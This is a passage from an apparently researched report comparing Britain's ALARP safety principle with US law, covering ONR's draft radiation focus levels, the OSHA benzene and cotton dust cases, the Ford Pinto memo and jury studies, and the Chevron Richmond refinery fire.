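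The old name, "objective", encouraged that mistake. A designer who reads that the objective is 0.02 mSv will naturally try to reach it, whatever it costs. ONR's defenders said the objectives were only a guide for inspectors on when to stop, but ONR had also written that they reflected modern standards and expectations. The new name, "focus level", describes what the inspector will do and doesn't set a target for the designer.

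The draft also raises two of the three levels for individual doses in normal operation:

| Person | Basic safety level | Old objective | Draft focus level | Yearly risk of death at the draft level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee working with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| Other employee on the site | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 1 in 40,000 |
| Anyone off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 |

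The risks in the last column assume a risk of 5 per cent per sievert. The new public level is five times the old one and no longer matches the framework, because the draft keeps 1 in 1,000,000 as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk. ONR has in effect decided to stop pressing for lower routine doses while the risk is still above the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

The draft's levels for accidents remain demanding. The basic safety level for an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the focus level is 1 in 10 million. HSE's guideline for a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more, so the draft's basic safety level is 20 times stricter for an accident twice as deadly, although the draft's level also counts deaths from cancer many years later.

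A new name may not change behaviour much. A company that gets below 0.1 mSv still avoids further questions, so it has good reason to treat the number as a target. The draft allows operators to depart from ONR's principles, but they must still satisfy inspectors that the alternative is equally safe, which is the argument that, according to Fingleton, companies prefer to avoid. The legal duty also continues to apply below the focus level.

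ONR was supposed to build the panel's findings into its new principles, but its consultation closed on 18 September without the new definitions of risk. Wangmo reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that the definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of that month. The centre found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

The regulator has moved faster than ministers. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has issued new guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases. ONR's policy on relevant good practice followed at the end of September, and it lets inspectors draw on practice in industries beyond nuclear power. ONR can make these changes itself, but only ministers can make the section 15 regulations that would redefine "grossly disproportionate".

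## Benzene and cotton dust: how US law weighs cost in workplace safety

British ministers plan to define gross disproportion by regulation, but each operator would still apply the definition to its own site. American workplace law gives most of that judgement to an agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can set national limits on workplace dangers under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Two Supreme Court cases largely settled how risk and cost may affect those limits.

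### Benzene: the agency must first show a significant risk

Manufacturers use benzene in motor fuel, solvents, detergents and pesticides. Breathing it at high concentrations can damage the blood, and by the mid-1970s studies had linked it to leukaemia. OSHA then limited workers' exposure to 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1977 government researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm the following year.

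OSHA had no estimate of how many workers would develop leukaemia at 10 ppm. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no exposure is safe and set the lowest limit that industry could meet and still survive. When it invited comments, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, described the new limit as expensive protection for relatively few people. OSHA estimated that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment, plus around $200 million in other costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The initial cost per protected worker would be $1,390 in the rubber industry but $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

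The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four, though no set of reasons won a majority. The Act defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. Before setting a limit, OSHA therefore had to show that existing conditions more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that a change would reduce it.

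Stevens left OSHA to decide which risks are significant. He gave as examples a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water, which is clearly not significant, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour, which might well be. OSHA later used a benchmark of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life, or about 1 in 45,000 a year. OSHA cannot set a standard for a risk that is not significant, even if reducing it would be cheap, whereas the British duty has no such lower limit.

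An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000, which falls in the middle region of the British framework. A British employer could probably show that such a risk was ALARP, because the continuing costs alone would be about $100 million in 1978 money for each death prevented. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate but did not produce its own, and it lost the case. The lack of a measured risk counts against the regulator in American law, but against the employer in British law, as in *Edwards*.

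The gap took years to fill, and unions were still in court over benzene in 1986 (*In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, D.C. Circuit). In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with an estimate that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

The same requirement kept OSHA from setting a dust limit for cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers. But in 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk. Under ALARP, the mills would have had to justify not providing the checks.

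### Cotton dust: "feasible" means capable of being done

Stevens did not decide whether OSHA must also compare costs with benefits. Justice Powell would have required it, because he thought a standard could not be "reasonably necessary" if its cost was "wholly disproportionate" to its expected benefits, which is close to Asquith's test. The Court took up the question the next year, in a case about cotton mills.

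Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which often begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. At least 35,000 current and retired American mill workers, or 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn making, with higher limits for other work. It estimated that about 13 per cent of yarn workers would still get at least the mildest form of the disease, compared with 25 per cent under the industry's proposed limit of 500 micrograms.

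The risk was plainly significant, so the textile companies argued about cost, saying OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's benefits and its $656.5 million cost. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority, and Justice Powell took no part.

For toxic substances, the Act requires OSHA to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". Brennan gave "feasible" its dictionary meaning, "capable of being done". He concluded that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits, by putting workers' health above everything except what would make that protection unachievable. If a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms but 500 was feasible, requiring OSHA to follow the analysis would leave the word "feasible" with no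 effect.

Brennan also cited laws in which Congress had asked for a comparison of costs and benefits. A 1978 law on offshore drilling requires the safest economically feasible technology, unless the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient to justify" the extra costs. This test resembles gross disproportion, but a government official makes the judgement instead of the drilling company.

A limit must be technically and economically feasible. OSHA rejected the union's proposal of 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. A limit is economically feasible if the industry as a whole can remain profitable and competitive, even if some weak firms close. OSHA relied on a study that found the industry could survive a standard costing $2.7 billion, about four times OSHA's own estimate of the cost.

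This test is closer to the old British duty to do whatever is "practicable" than to ALARP. A mill might have to spend far more than the benefit was worth to get its dust down to 200 micrograms, which ALARP would not require. Once it met that limit, it could stop, even if a cheap fan would halve the remaining dust. The ruling covers only toxic substances and similar health hazards. The Court left open whether rules on other dangers, such as unguarded machines, must pass a cost-benefit test.

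### One decision for a whole industry

OSHA reached its decision on cotton dust through a public process that American lawyers call notice and comment. It published a proposal in December 1976, gave people 90 days to comment and held hearings in three cities. Companies, workers, scientists and economists took part, and the record grew to about 105,000 pages. The final standard and OSHA's reasons for it filled 69 pages.

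Companies or unions can then ask a court to review the standard. The judges check whether the agency followed the statute and whether "substantial evidence" in the record supports its findings, but they do not redo the analysis. The agency must also have given its reasons when it issued the standard. OSHA had required mills to protect the pay of workers who changed jobs because they could not wear a respirator. The Court set that requirement aside because OSHA had not explained how protecting pay would improve health, although its lawyers later offered a plausible explanation.

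Presidents have also required agencies to compare costs with benefits. In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only where the economic benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires a reasoned finding that a rule's benefits justify its costs. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews important rules before agencies issue them. These orders apply only as far as the law permits, so OSHA must analyse the costs and benefits of a major limit on a toxic substance but cannot weaken the limit just because the costs exceed the benefits.

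| Question | ALARP | OSHA limit on a toxic substance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The dutyholder, for its own site | The agency, for one or more industries |
| When? | Before the work begins, and again as conditions change | When the agency writes or revises the standard |
| On what record? | The dutyholder's own assessment, which outsiders may never see | Published evidence, comments and hearings |
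| Who can object? | Mainly inspectors, and injured people or prosecutors after an accident | Anyone can comment, and companies and unions can sue before enforcement begins |
| Who must prove what? | The dutyholder must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more | The agency must show that the risk is significant and the limit feasible |
| When does cost excuse inaction? | When it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit | When it would threaten the industry as a whole |

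The American process gives workers a chance to object before anyone is hurt. In the cotton dust case, for example, unions challenged the standard in the lower court as too weak. Workers at a British factory, by contrast, may not know which measures their employer has rejected as too expensive.

A single national decision is also cruder. Some unions told OSHA that certain industries could get well below 1 ppm of benzene, but OSHA set the same limit for all of them, largely for administrative convenience. Britain's rules for asbestos and lead avoid this problem because the employer's duty continues below the fixed limit.

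The agency also depends on companies for information. In the cotton dust hearings, an industry witness said that almost all the information behind his cost figures was confidential and that he could not reveal his sources. OSHA used his estimate anyway, because it had nothing better. In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal gave employers' better access to information as a reason for making them prove their case. OSHA also put the burden of proof on employers in one part of its cotton dust standard, which excused a mill from installing dust controls if the mill could prove they were infeasible.

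### Why American law resists an open standard

The first legal objection is fair notice: the Constitution's guarantee of due process bars punishment under a law too vague to tell people what it forbids. An employer can check compliance with a limit of 1 ppm by measuring the air, but under ALARP it may have to guess whether a court will consider a cost of three times the benefit grossly disproportionate. However, American law punishes people under some open standards. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal liability for unreasonable restraints of trade, and Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. An American ALARP statute would face a challenge on this ground but would not necessarily fail.

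A second objection is that Congress may not delegate lawmaking power to an agency without some principle to guide it. Stevens thought that OSHA's policy on carcinogens, which did not require a significant risk, might give the agency unconstitutionally broad power over industry. Justice Rehnquist went further and said that Congress had avoided the hard choice between lives and money by writing "feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage".

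Rehnquist's objection has not prevailed. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's broad power to set safety standards, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2025 the Court rejected a similar challenge to a telecommunications programme. The objection also applies only partly to ALARP, because the employer makes the initial judgement and a court has the final say. It would matter more if Congress told an agency to choose the disproportion factor without saying how.

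Fixed limits are also easier to enforce. An inspector can compare an air sample with the limit, without judging whether a cost is disproportionate. A small firm without safety engineers may also prefer a fixed limit to having to argue that its precautions are sufficient.

Robert A. Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, gives a broader explanation in *Adversarial Legalism* (2001). He argues that Americans want the government to protect them but distrust concentrated power, whether officials or companies hold it. They therefore control both with detailed rules, formal procedures and lawsuits. Other rich democracies leave more to expert officials, who negotiate with firms. ALARP depends on trust, because the public must rely on the operator's analysis and the operator must rely on the inspector not to demand too much.

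British experience partly supports the distrust. ORR does not routinely examine rail operators' judgements, and Fingleton found nuclear companies unwilling to challenge their regulator. But Kagan also thinks the American method is slow, costly and unpredictable. The dispute over benzene lasted a decade and ended with the limit OSHA had first chosen.

### Open duties in American law

The United States already has an open-ended safety duty. Section 5(a)(1) of the 1970 Act, the general duty clause, requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA uses the clause where no specific standard applies. For example, the trade magazine ISHN reports that OSHA relies on it to protect workers from extreme heat.

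OSHA also used it against SeaWorld after a killer whale killed a trainer in Florida in 2010. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had to keep trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance from the whales during shows. No regulation had required this, so SeaWorld learned its exact duty only afterwards, as can happen to a dutyholder in Britain.

The clause still differs from ALARP in its burden of proof and its penalties. OSHA must prove that the hazard was recognised and that it could feasibly have been reduced, whereas section 40 puts the burden on the British employer. A breach of the clause leads only to a civil penalty, because the Act's criminal penalty for wilful violations that kill a worker covers specific standards but not the general duty. An open duty is therefore more acceptable in American law when the government carries the burden of proof and a breach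 cannot lead to prison.

American officials have sometimes weighed costs case by case too. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) hears employers' appeals against OSHA's citations. In a 1976 case involving Continental Can, it held that deciding whether controls were economically feasible meant weighing "all relevant cost and benefit factors". It reconsidered that approach in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) because of the cotton dust ruling.

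OSHA still compared costs when it enforced its noise rules. It generally did not make employers quieten machinery if ear protection worked and cost less. In 2010 it proposed to end that policy, but it withdrew the proposal three months later, after employers objected.

American law has a strong tendency to resist open standards, but there are many exceptions. Juries decide after an injury whether a company acted reasonably, and nuclear regulations have long required radiation doses to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable".

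### *Loper Bright* and the changes of 2025 and 2026

For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. The benzene and cotton dust rulings predate the earlier practice and rest on the Court's own reading of the Act, so *Loper Bright* leaves them in place. Courts still defer to agencies on the facts.

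The Court added that Congress may give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", so Congress could still pass an ALARP law. But judges would decide what "grossly disproportionate" meant, and an agency manual recommending a factor of 3 or 10 would not bind them, just as British regulators' manuals do not bind British courts.

OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposes to stop using the clause against dangers that are essential to a performance or profession, if the employer cannot remove them without fundamentally changing the activity. The proposal adopts the reasoning of Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, in his SeaWorld dissent. He argued that Congress had not meant the clause's vague wording to let OSHA ban speeding in motor racing or punt returns in American football. OSHA also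 relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

The immediate effect would be small. OSHA estimates that the change would affect about 1,500 workers and save employers about $514,000 a year, but it gives no figure for additional injuries. The same reasoning could apply to heat, because the clause is equally vague about it. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* opposes any narrowing of the clause. OSHA is also writing a specific heat standard, which would make the clause less important for heat hazards. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a revised proposal for December 2026 and a final rule for October 2027.

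The White House has changed how agencies count costs. An executive order (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, reports that the 2026 plan targets 702 rules and projects savings of $1.5 trillion. Clinton's 1993 order remains in force, but Fraas and colleagues say that agencies are now instructed to repeal rules that no statute requires, whatever their benefits and costs, which they call a major departure from 45 years of practice.

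Critics say the remaining analysis is one-sided. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes a White House memo that lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, including greater "private freedom". Farber argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that agencies overlook key benefits of the rules they are removing. An analysis that counts the savings from repeal but overlooks the harm is weighted against safety, the opposite of ALARP.

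A president can make these changes quickly because the general requirement to compare costs and benefits comes mostly from executive orders. The significant-risk and feasibility tests are harder to change because they come from the 1970 Act, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it. OSHA had to publish proposals, invite comments and schedule public hearings even to revise the respirator requirements in its benzene and cotton dust standards. The hearings were due to begin in August 2026.

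## The Ford Pinto: what US juries make of written cost-benefit comparisons

OSHA compares cost with safety in public before it issues a rule, but American juries often make the comparison after an accident, when the victim's lawyers may have obtained the company's own calculations. The best-known of these calculations is in a memo on fuel fires that Ford wrote in 1973.

### What the memo calculated

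The memo considered an $11 change to every new car and light truck that would stop fuel leaking after a crash. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
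| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137 million |

Mother Jones made the memo famous with *Pinto Madness* (1977). The article reported that Ford had rushed the Pinto, a small cheap car, into production although crash tests had shown that its fuel system ruptured easily in rear-end collisions. It put the number of burn deaths at 500 or more. Many readers concluded that Ford had used the memo's calculation to decide against changing the Pinto's fuel tank. In 2000, MacCoun still wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford had rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis.

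Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected this version in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Overlawyered, a blog critical of American injury litigation, summarises the main points. Ford wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. The memo did not deal with rear impacts or with what Ford might have to pay victims. It covered American vehicles in general, which is why it counted 12.5 million of them. The Pinto had already been on sale for about three years when Ford wrote the memo.

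The $200,000 value for a death came from NHTSA, and the result depended on it. The benefits of the change would have matched its cost if each death had been valued at about $690,000. Adjusted for inflation, $200,000 was roughly a tenth of the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses now.

### Grimshaw v Ford

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another Ford hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles an hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, permanent injuries and sued.

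Justice Tamura's opinion for the California Court of Appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) set out the evidence. Ford's tests had shown the tank puncturing at 21 miles an hour. Individual fixes cost between $1.80 and $9.95 a car, and a package costing $15.30 would have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the fixes but went ahead with the car to save money.

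The most damaging document was a 1971 report known as exhibit 125, not the rollover memo. It recommended waiting until 1976 to fit a protective cover or lining to the fuel tanks of Ford's cars, at $4 to $8 each. Tamura puts the saving at $20.9 million, but the passage quoted in the judgment gives $10.9 million.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation, which the court reduced to $2.5 million to allow for earlier settlements. The jury also awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge thought punitive damages of 44 times the compensation were excessive, and cut them to $3.5 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award, holding that Ford had consciously disregarded the public's safety by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

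That phrase overstates what exhibit 125 contains. The passages in the judgment give the cost of the remedies and the saving from delay, but do not estimate how many people would be burned in the meantime. A British company could not have used such a report to show gross disproportion, because it leaves out the benefit of the remedies. *Grimshaw* is therefore weak evidence that American law punishes a company for making an honest comparison of cost and risk. Ford lost largely because it knew about a serious danger and cheap remedies, and that knowledge would have counted heavily against it under ALARP too.

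Whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous depends on which accidents are counted. In Schwartz's figures, collected in *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005), there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire each year for every million Pintos on the road, against 7.3 for small cars in general. But a later Ford analysis put the Pinto's death rate in rear impacts followed by fire, the kind of accident that killed Gray, about 22 per cent above that of comparable cars. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, after NHTSA made an initial finding that they were defective.

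### The American negligence formula

American law does not require companies to spend without limit on safety. The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of government flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board.

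Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner was negligent if

B < P × L

Hand concluded that somebody should have been aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and barges were constantly being moved about.

Hand's B is the cost of the precaution, which the chemical plant calculation called C. Using Hand's letters, ALARP requires the precaution unless

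B > k × P × L

where k is the disproportion factor. For a measure that only reduces the danger, P is the reduction in the probability of harm.

The two tests disagree whenever a precaution costs more than its benefit, but not grossly more. In Ford's rollover figures, for example, the precaution cost $11 per vehicle and had an expected benefit of $3.96 per vehicle ($49.5 million divided by 12.5 million vehicles).

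| Test | Most the company must spend on each vehicle | Must it make the $11 change? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carroll Towing* | $3.96 | No |
| ALARP, k = 2 | $7.92 | No |
| ALARP, k = 3 | $11.88 | Yes |
| ALARP, k = 10 | $39.60 | Yes |

This is only an illustration, because British vehicle standards, not ALARP, govern the design of family cars. The result also depends heavily on the value given to a life. If Ford had valued each death at $2 million, both tests would have required the change.

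American jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. For defective products, California's rule is more favorable to the company, at least on paper. The state's Supreme Court set out the rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, decided two weeks before the *Grimshaw* case went to the jury. Under *Barker*, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it caused the injury and the manufacturer fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

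The second branch puts the burden of proof on the company, as section 40 does in Britain, and seems to encourage the company to write down its reasoning. According to Danley, Schwartz thought that *Barker* encouraged manufacturers to weigh such trade-offs, but that many were reluctant to do so because jurors still found it unconscionable.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Viscusi (2000) surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service to test whether jurors react that way. Each considered a car accident. In some versions the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the risk, and in others it had not. The versions also differed in the quality of the analysis and the value it placed on a life.

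People awarded punitive damages more often when the company had compared costs and benefits. Even a sound analysis, of the kind government agencies use, did not make these awards less likely. Companies that put a higher value on life received larger penalties. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is available. A juror who sees that the company valued a life at several million dollars starts from that sum when setting the penalty.

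Any value a company puts on a life in writing can therefore count against it in court, because a low value looks callous and a high one may increase the award. Still, a company that uses a high value will fit more safety devices and should have fewer accidents to defend, an advantage the experiment could not measure.

A second study, by Viscusi (2002) in *Punitive Damages*, also found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. In a further experiment, people could not or would not follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

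Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than the jurors and were less inclined to expect zero risk. The jurors made their worst errors when an accident was improbable but very destructive, which is when British regulators most want a detailed ALARP assessment.

These results are limited because they all come from one researcher, and people answering a survey do not hear witnesses or deliberate with eleven others. Deliberation may not help, though, because it made awards larger and less predictable in related mock-jury experiments. MacCoun thought the main finding unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto. In a related study of hindsight, Viscusi and Reid Hastie argued that jurors overestimate how likely an accident had looked beforehand. Lempert attacked the case for reform they built on that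 study in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

The jurors may also have had a better reason than Viscusi allows, because punitive damages depend partly on what the defendant knew. A written analysis proves that the company knew people would be hurt, whereas a company without one may simply have been careless. Treating the first company more severely fits the legal idea of conscious disregard. But it is a mistake when the analysis shows that the precaution was not worth its cost, because the company then had no duty under Hand's formula to take it.

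Real verdicts are consistent with the experiments. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's own analysis of both fire risks and the cost of design changes. A judge later cut the award to about $1 billion.

In another case, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suspects that jurors compare the 50 cents with the child's death, rather than the total cost across all vehicles with the number of deaths it would prevent. But these are cases that companies lost. If a jury found a company not reckless because of its analysis, or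 a victim decided not to sue because of it, few people would hear about it.

### Do companies stop writing?

A record of why a company left out a safety measure helps its defence in Britain, but in the United States it may be the best evidence the victim's lawyer has. An American company therefore has a reason not to write one, even if its decision was sound.

In the 1970s and 1980s, all the major American carmakers studied the costs and risks of safety features in detail. Juries and newspapers punished them for it, and Viscusi (2015) argues in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that the companies gave up the practice as a result.

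The main evidence is GM's handling of a faulty ignition switch that caused at least 13 deaths. In 2014 regulators fined the company $35 million, the maximum, for failing to report the defect. GM commissioned a 315-page investigation that mentions no study of the switch's safety. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". At safety meetings, managers would agree that somebody should act while knowing that nobody would, a habit known inside the company as the "GM nod".

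This fits the theory but does not prove it. A large bureaucracy can avoid responsibility without pressure from juries, and Viscusi says only that the earlier verdicts were a likely cause. The ban on "defect" also suggests that GM feared more than written cost-benefit comparisons, since it discouraged staff from recording that a danger existed. If lawsuits have that effect, they interfere with the first stage of an ALARP assessment, identifying the danger, as well as the last, deciding whether a remedy is worth its cost.

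American companies still write risk analyses all the time. OSHA's rules require refineries and chemical plants to analyse their process hazards, and nuclear operators calculate the probability of accidents. Ford wrote its rollover memo to influence a regulator. Some companies may prefer hiding documents to not writing them. *Ford Hid SUV Rollover Evidence For Decades*, by the environmental campaign group EWG, alleges that Ford's lawyers gathered more than 100 engineering documents on the Bronco II before production and told engineers to "sanitize" them, and that about half disappeared.

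The objection refutes the broad claim that liability stops companies from writing about risk. It is weaker against the narrower claim that liability stops them from writing down why they rejected a safety measure. A hazard analysis can list what might go wrong and what prevents it without saying how many deaths would justify spending another million dollars. In an ALARP assessment, however, the company has to explain why it left out a measure that would have made people safer. A victim's lawyer would read that explanation to the jury, and American regulators seldom require companies to write one.

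### Juries, punitive damages and disclosure

Disclosure before trial explains less of the difference between the United States and England than one might expect. American lawyers can demand a wide range of internal documents and question employees under oath. English rules are narrower, but a party must still normally disclose documents that harm its own case, and the standard list for workplace injury claims includes the employer's risk assessments. An English employer with five or more staff must record the significant findings of those assessments, so it cannot lawfully avoid disclosing them by keeping no record.

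Juries matter more in the United States than in England, where a judge sitting alone decides almost every injury claim. A jury may try a serious prosecution under the 1974 Act, and could react to an ALARP assessment much as Viscusi's participants did. But it decides only whether the company is guilty. The judge sets the fine using published guidelines, which treat cutting costs at the expense of safety as a reason to increase it. British law therefore also punishes companies for saving money at other people's risk, but an angry jury cannot set the amount.

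Punitive damages are probably the largest difference. English courts call them exemplary damages and confine them mainly to abuses by officials and to defendants who calculated that a wrong would earn them more than they would pay in compensation. A company that decided paying burn victims was cheaper than moving a fuel tank might fall into the second category, but such awards are very rare in injury cases. In *Baker*, Pretty Polly's memorandum on hearing damage made it liable earlier than its competitors, but the company paid only compensation.

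The risk of very large punitive awards in the United States has shrunk since the Supreme Court's 2003 *State Farm* decision, which held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision* reports that a California appeal court, which had upheld $290 million in punitive damages against Ford on about $5 million in compensation, reversed itself after the Supreme Court ordered it to look at the case again. The judges also reconsidered *Grimshaw*. The original punitive award in that case, at 44 times the compensation, would almost certainly fail today, while the reduced award of 1.4 times would be well within the limit. A company that kills many people can still face enormous claims, because the limit rises with the compensation.

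The threat also depends on who could be hurt. American workers injured on the job generally receive workers' compensation, a form of insurance, and cannot sue their employer for negligence. A factory owner who writes down why he rejected a machine guard therefore risks much less than a carmaker that writes down why it rejected a safer fuel tank. The legal risk is greater when an accident could also hurt customers or neighbours, who can sue, as at a chemical plant.

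Viscusi proposes that companies use the government's value of a statistical life and receive legal protection for their risk analyses. Some federal courts have recognised a limited privilege that keeps a company's self-critical reviews out of a lawsuit. But secrecy would work badly under ALARP, because inspectors and courts need to see the reasoning to challenge it. A rule that let jurors read the analysis but stopped them from treating its mere existence as proof of malice would protect the company without hiding the decision. Viscusi's second study gives some reason to doubt that jurors would follow such an instruction.

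## The Richmond refinery fire: a proposal to bring ALARP to the United States

Like Ford, Chevron received written warnings from its own engineers. In the ten years before a pipe burst at its refinery in Richmond, California, they repeatedly recommended inspecting every component of such pipes, but managers did not act on the advice. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine companies or write rules, concluded that American law did not oblige a refinery to keep reducing its risks. Its staff proposed that California adopt the British system.

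### The pipe and the warnings

The pipe carried hot oil from a unit that distils crude. Crude oil contains sulphur compounds, which react with the iron in hot steel and gradually thin it. This sulphidation corrosion occurs in every refinery, and it thins carbon steel much faster than high-chromium steel. On 6 August 2012 a 52-inch length of the pipe, which was made of carbon steel, ruptured. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire. All escaped without serious injury, but smoke spread across the area and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

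The Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) describes several missed chances to prevent the rupture. An inspector had recommended replacing the pipe with a chromium steel, but in 2006 Chevron approved the change for only a small section and left the piece that later failed in service. In January 2007 the same kind of corrosion burst another pipe in the unit and started a fire. Chevron told county officials that it had upgraded the unit's pipework, but it had replaced only the piece that broke.

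In 2009 a team analysed the unit's hazards without the company's corrosion specialists, and did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in this pipe. The team listed general safeguards, such as suitable metals and an effective inspection programme, but did not check whether they worked. Chevron had also started using crude with more sulphur without properly assessing how it would affect the pipe. When the pipe began to leak, the company hoped to clamp it and avoid a shutdown.

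Under ALARP, Chevron would have had to prove that better steel cost grossly more than it was worth. The board's investigators found no thorough written analysis of the safer designs that employees had suggested, so Chevron, like the Coal Board in *Edwards*, would have had no evidence to support its decision.

### Why American rules did not require more

Since 1992 OSHA's process safety management standard has governed refineries and other plants that handle dangerous chemicals. California enforced its own, almost identical version. Both required companies to identify, evaluate and control their hazards, but neither specified how far to reduce the risk. A company did not have to show that its safeguards were effective or send its hazard analysis to the regulator, and the regulator did not have to judge the quality of the analysis. The Chemical Safety Board calls such rules "activity-based"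 because a company can comply by completing a task, regardless of the result.

After the fire, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, cited Chevron for ignoring an industry document on sulphidation corrosion that Chevron had helped to develop. The document used "should" and never "shall", so it recommended that refineries inspect every component but did not require it. Cal/OSHA did not cite Chevron for narrowing the 2006 upgrade or for failing to test its safeguards.

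The agency was also badly understaffed. Seven inspectors and a manager oversaw nearly 1,700 sites, including 14 refineries, and only one of the eight had a technical background. Three planned inspections at Richmond before the fire had led to no citations or fines.

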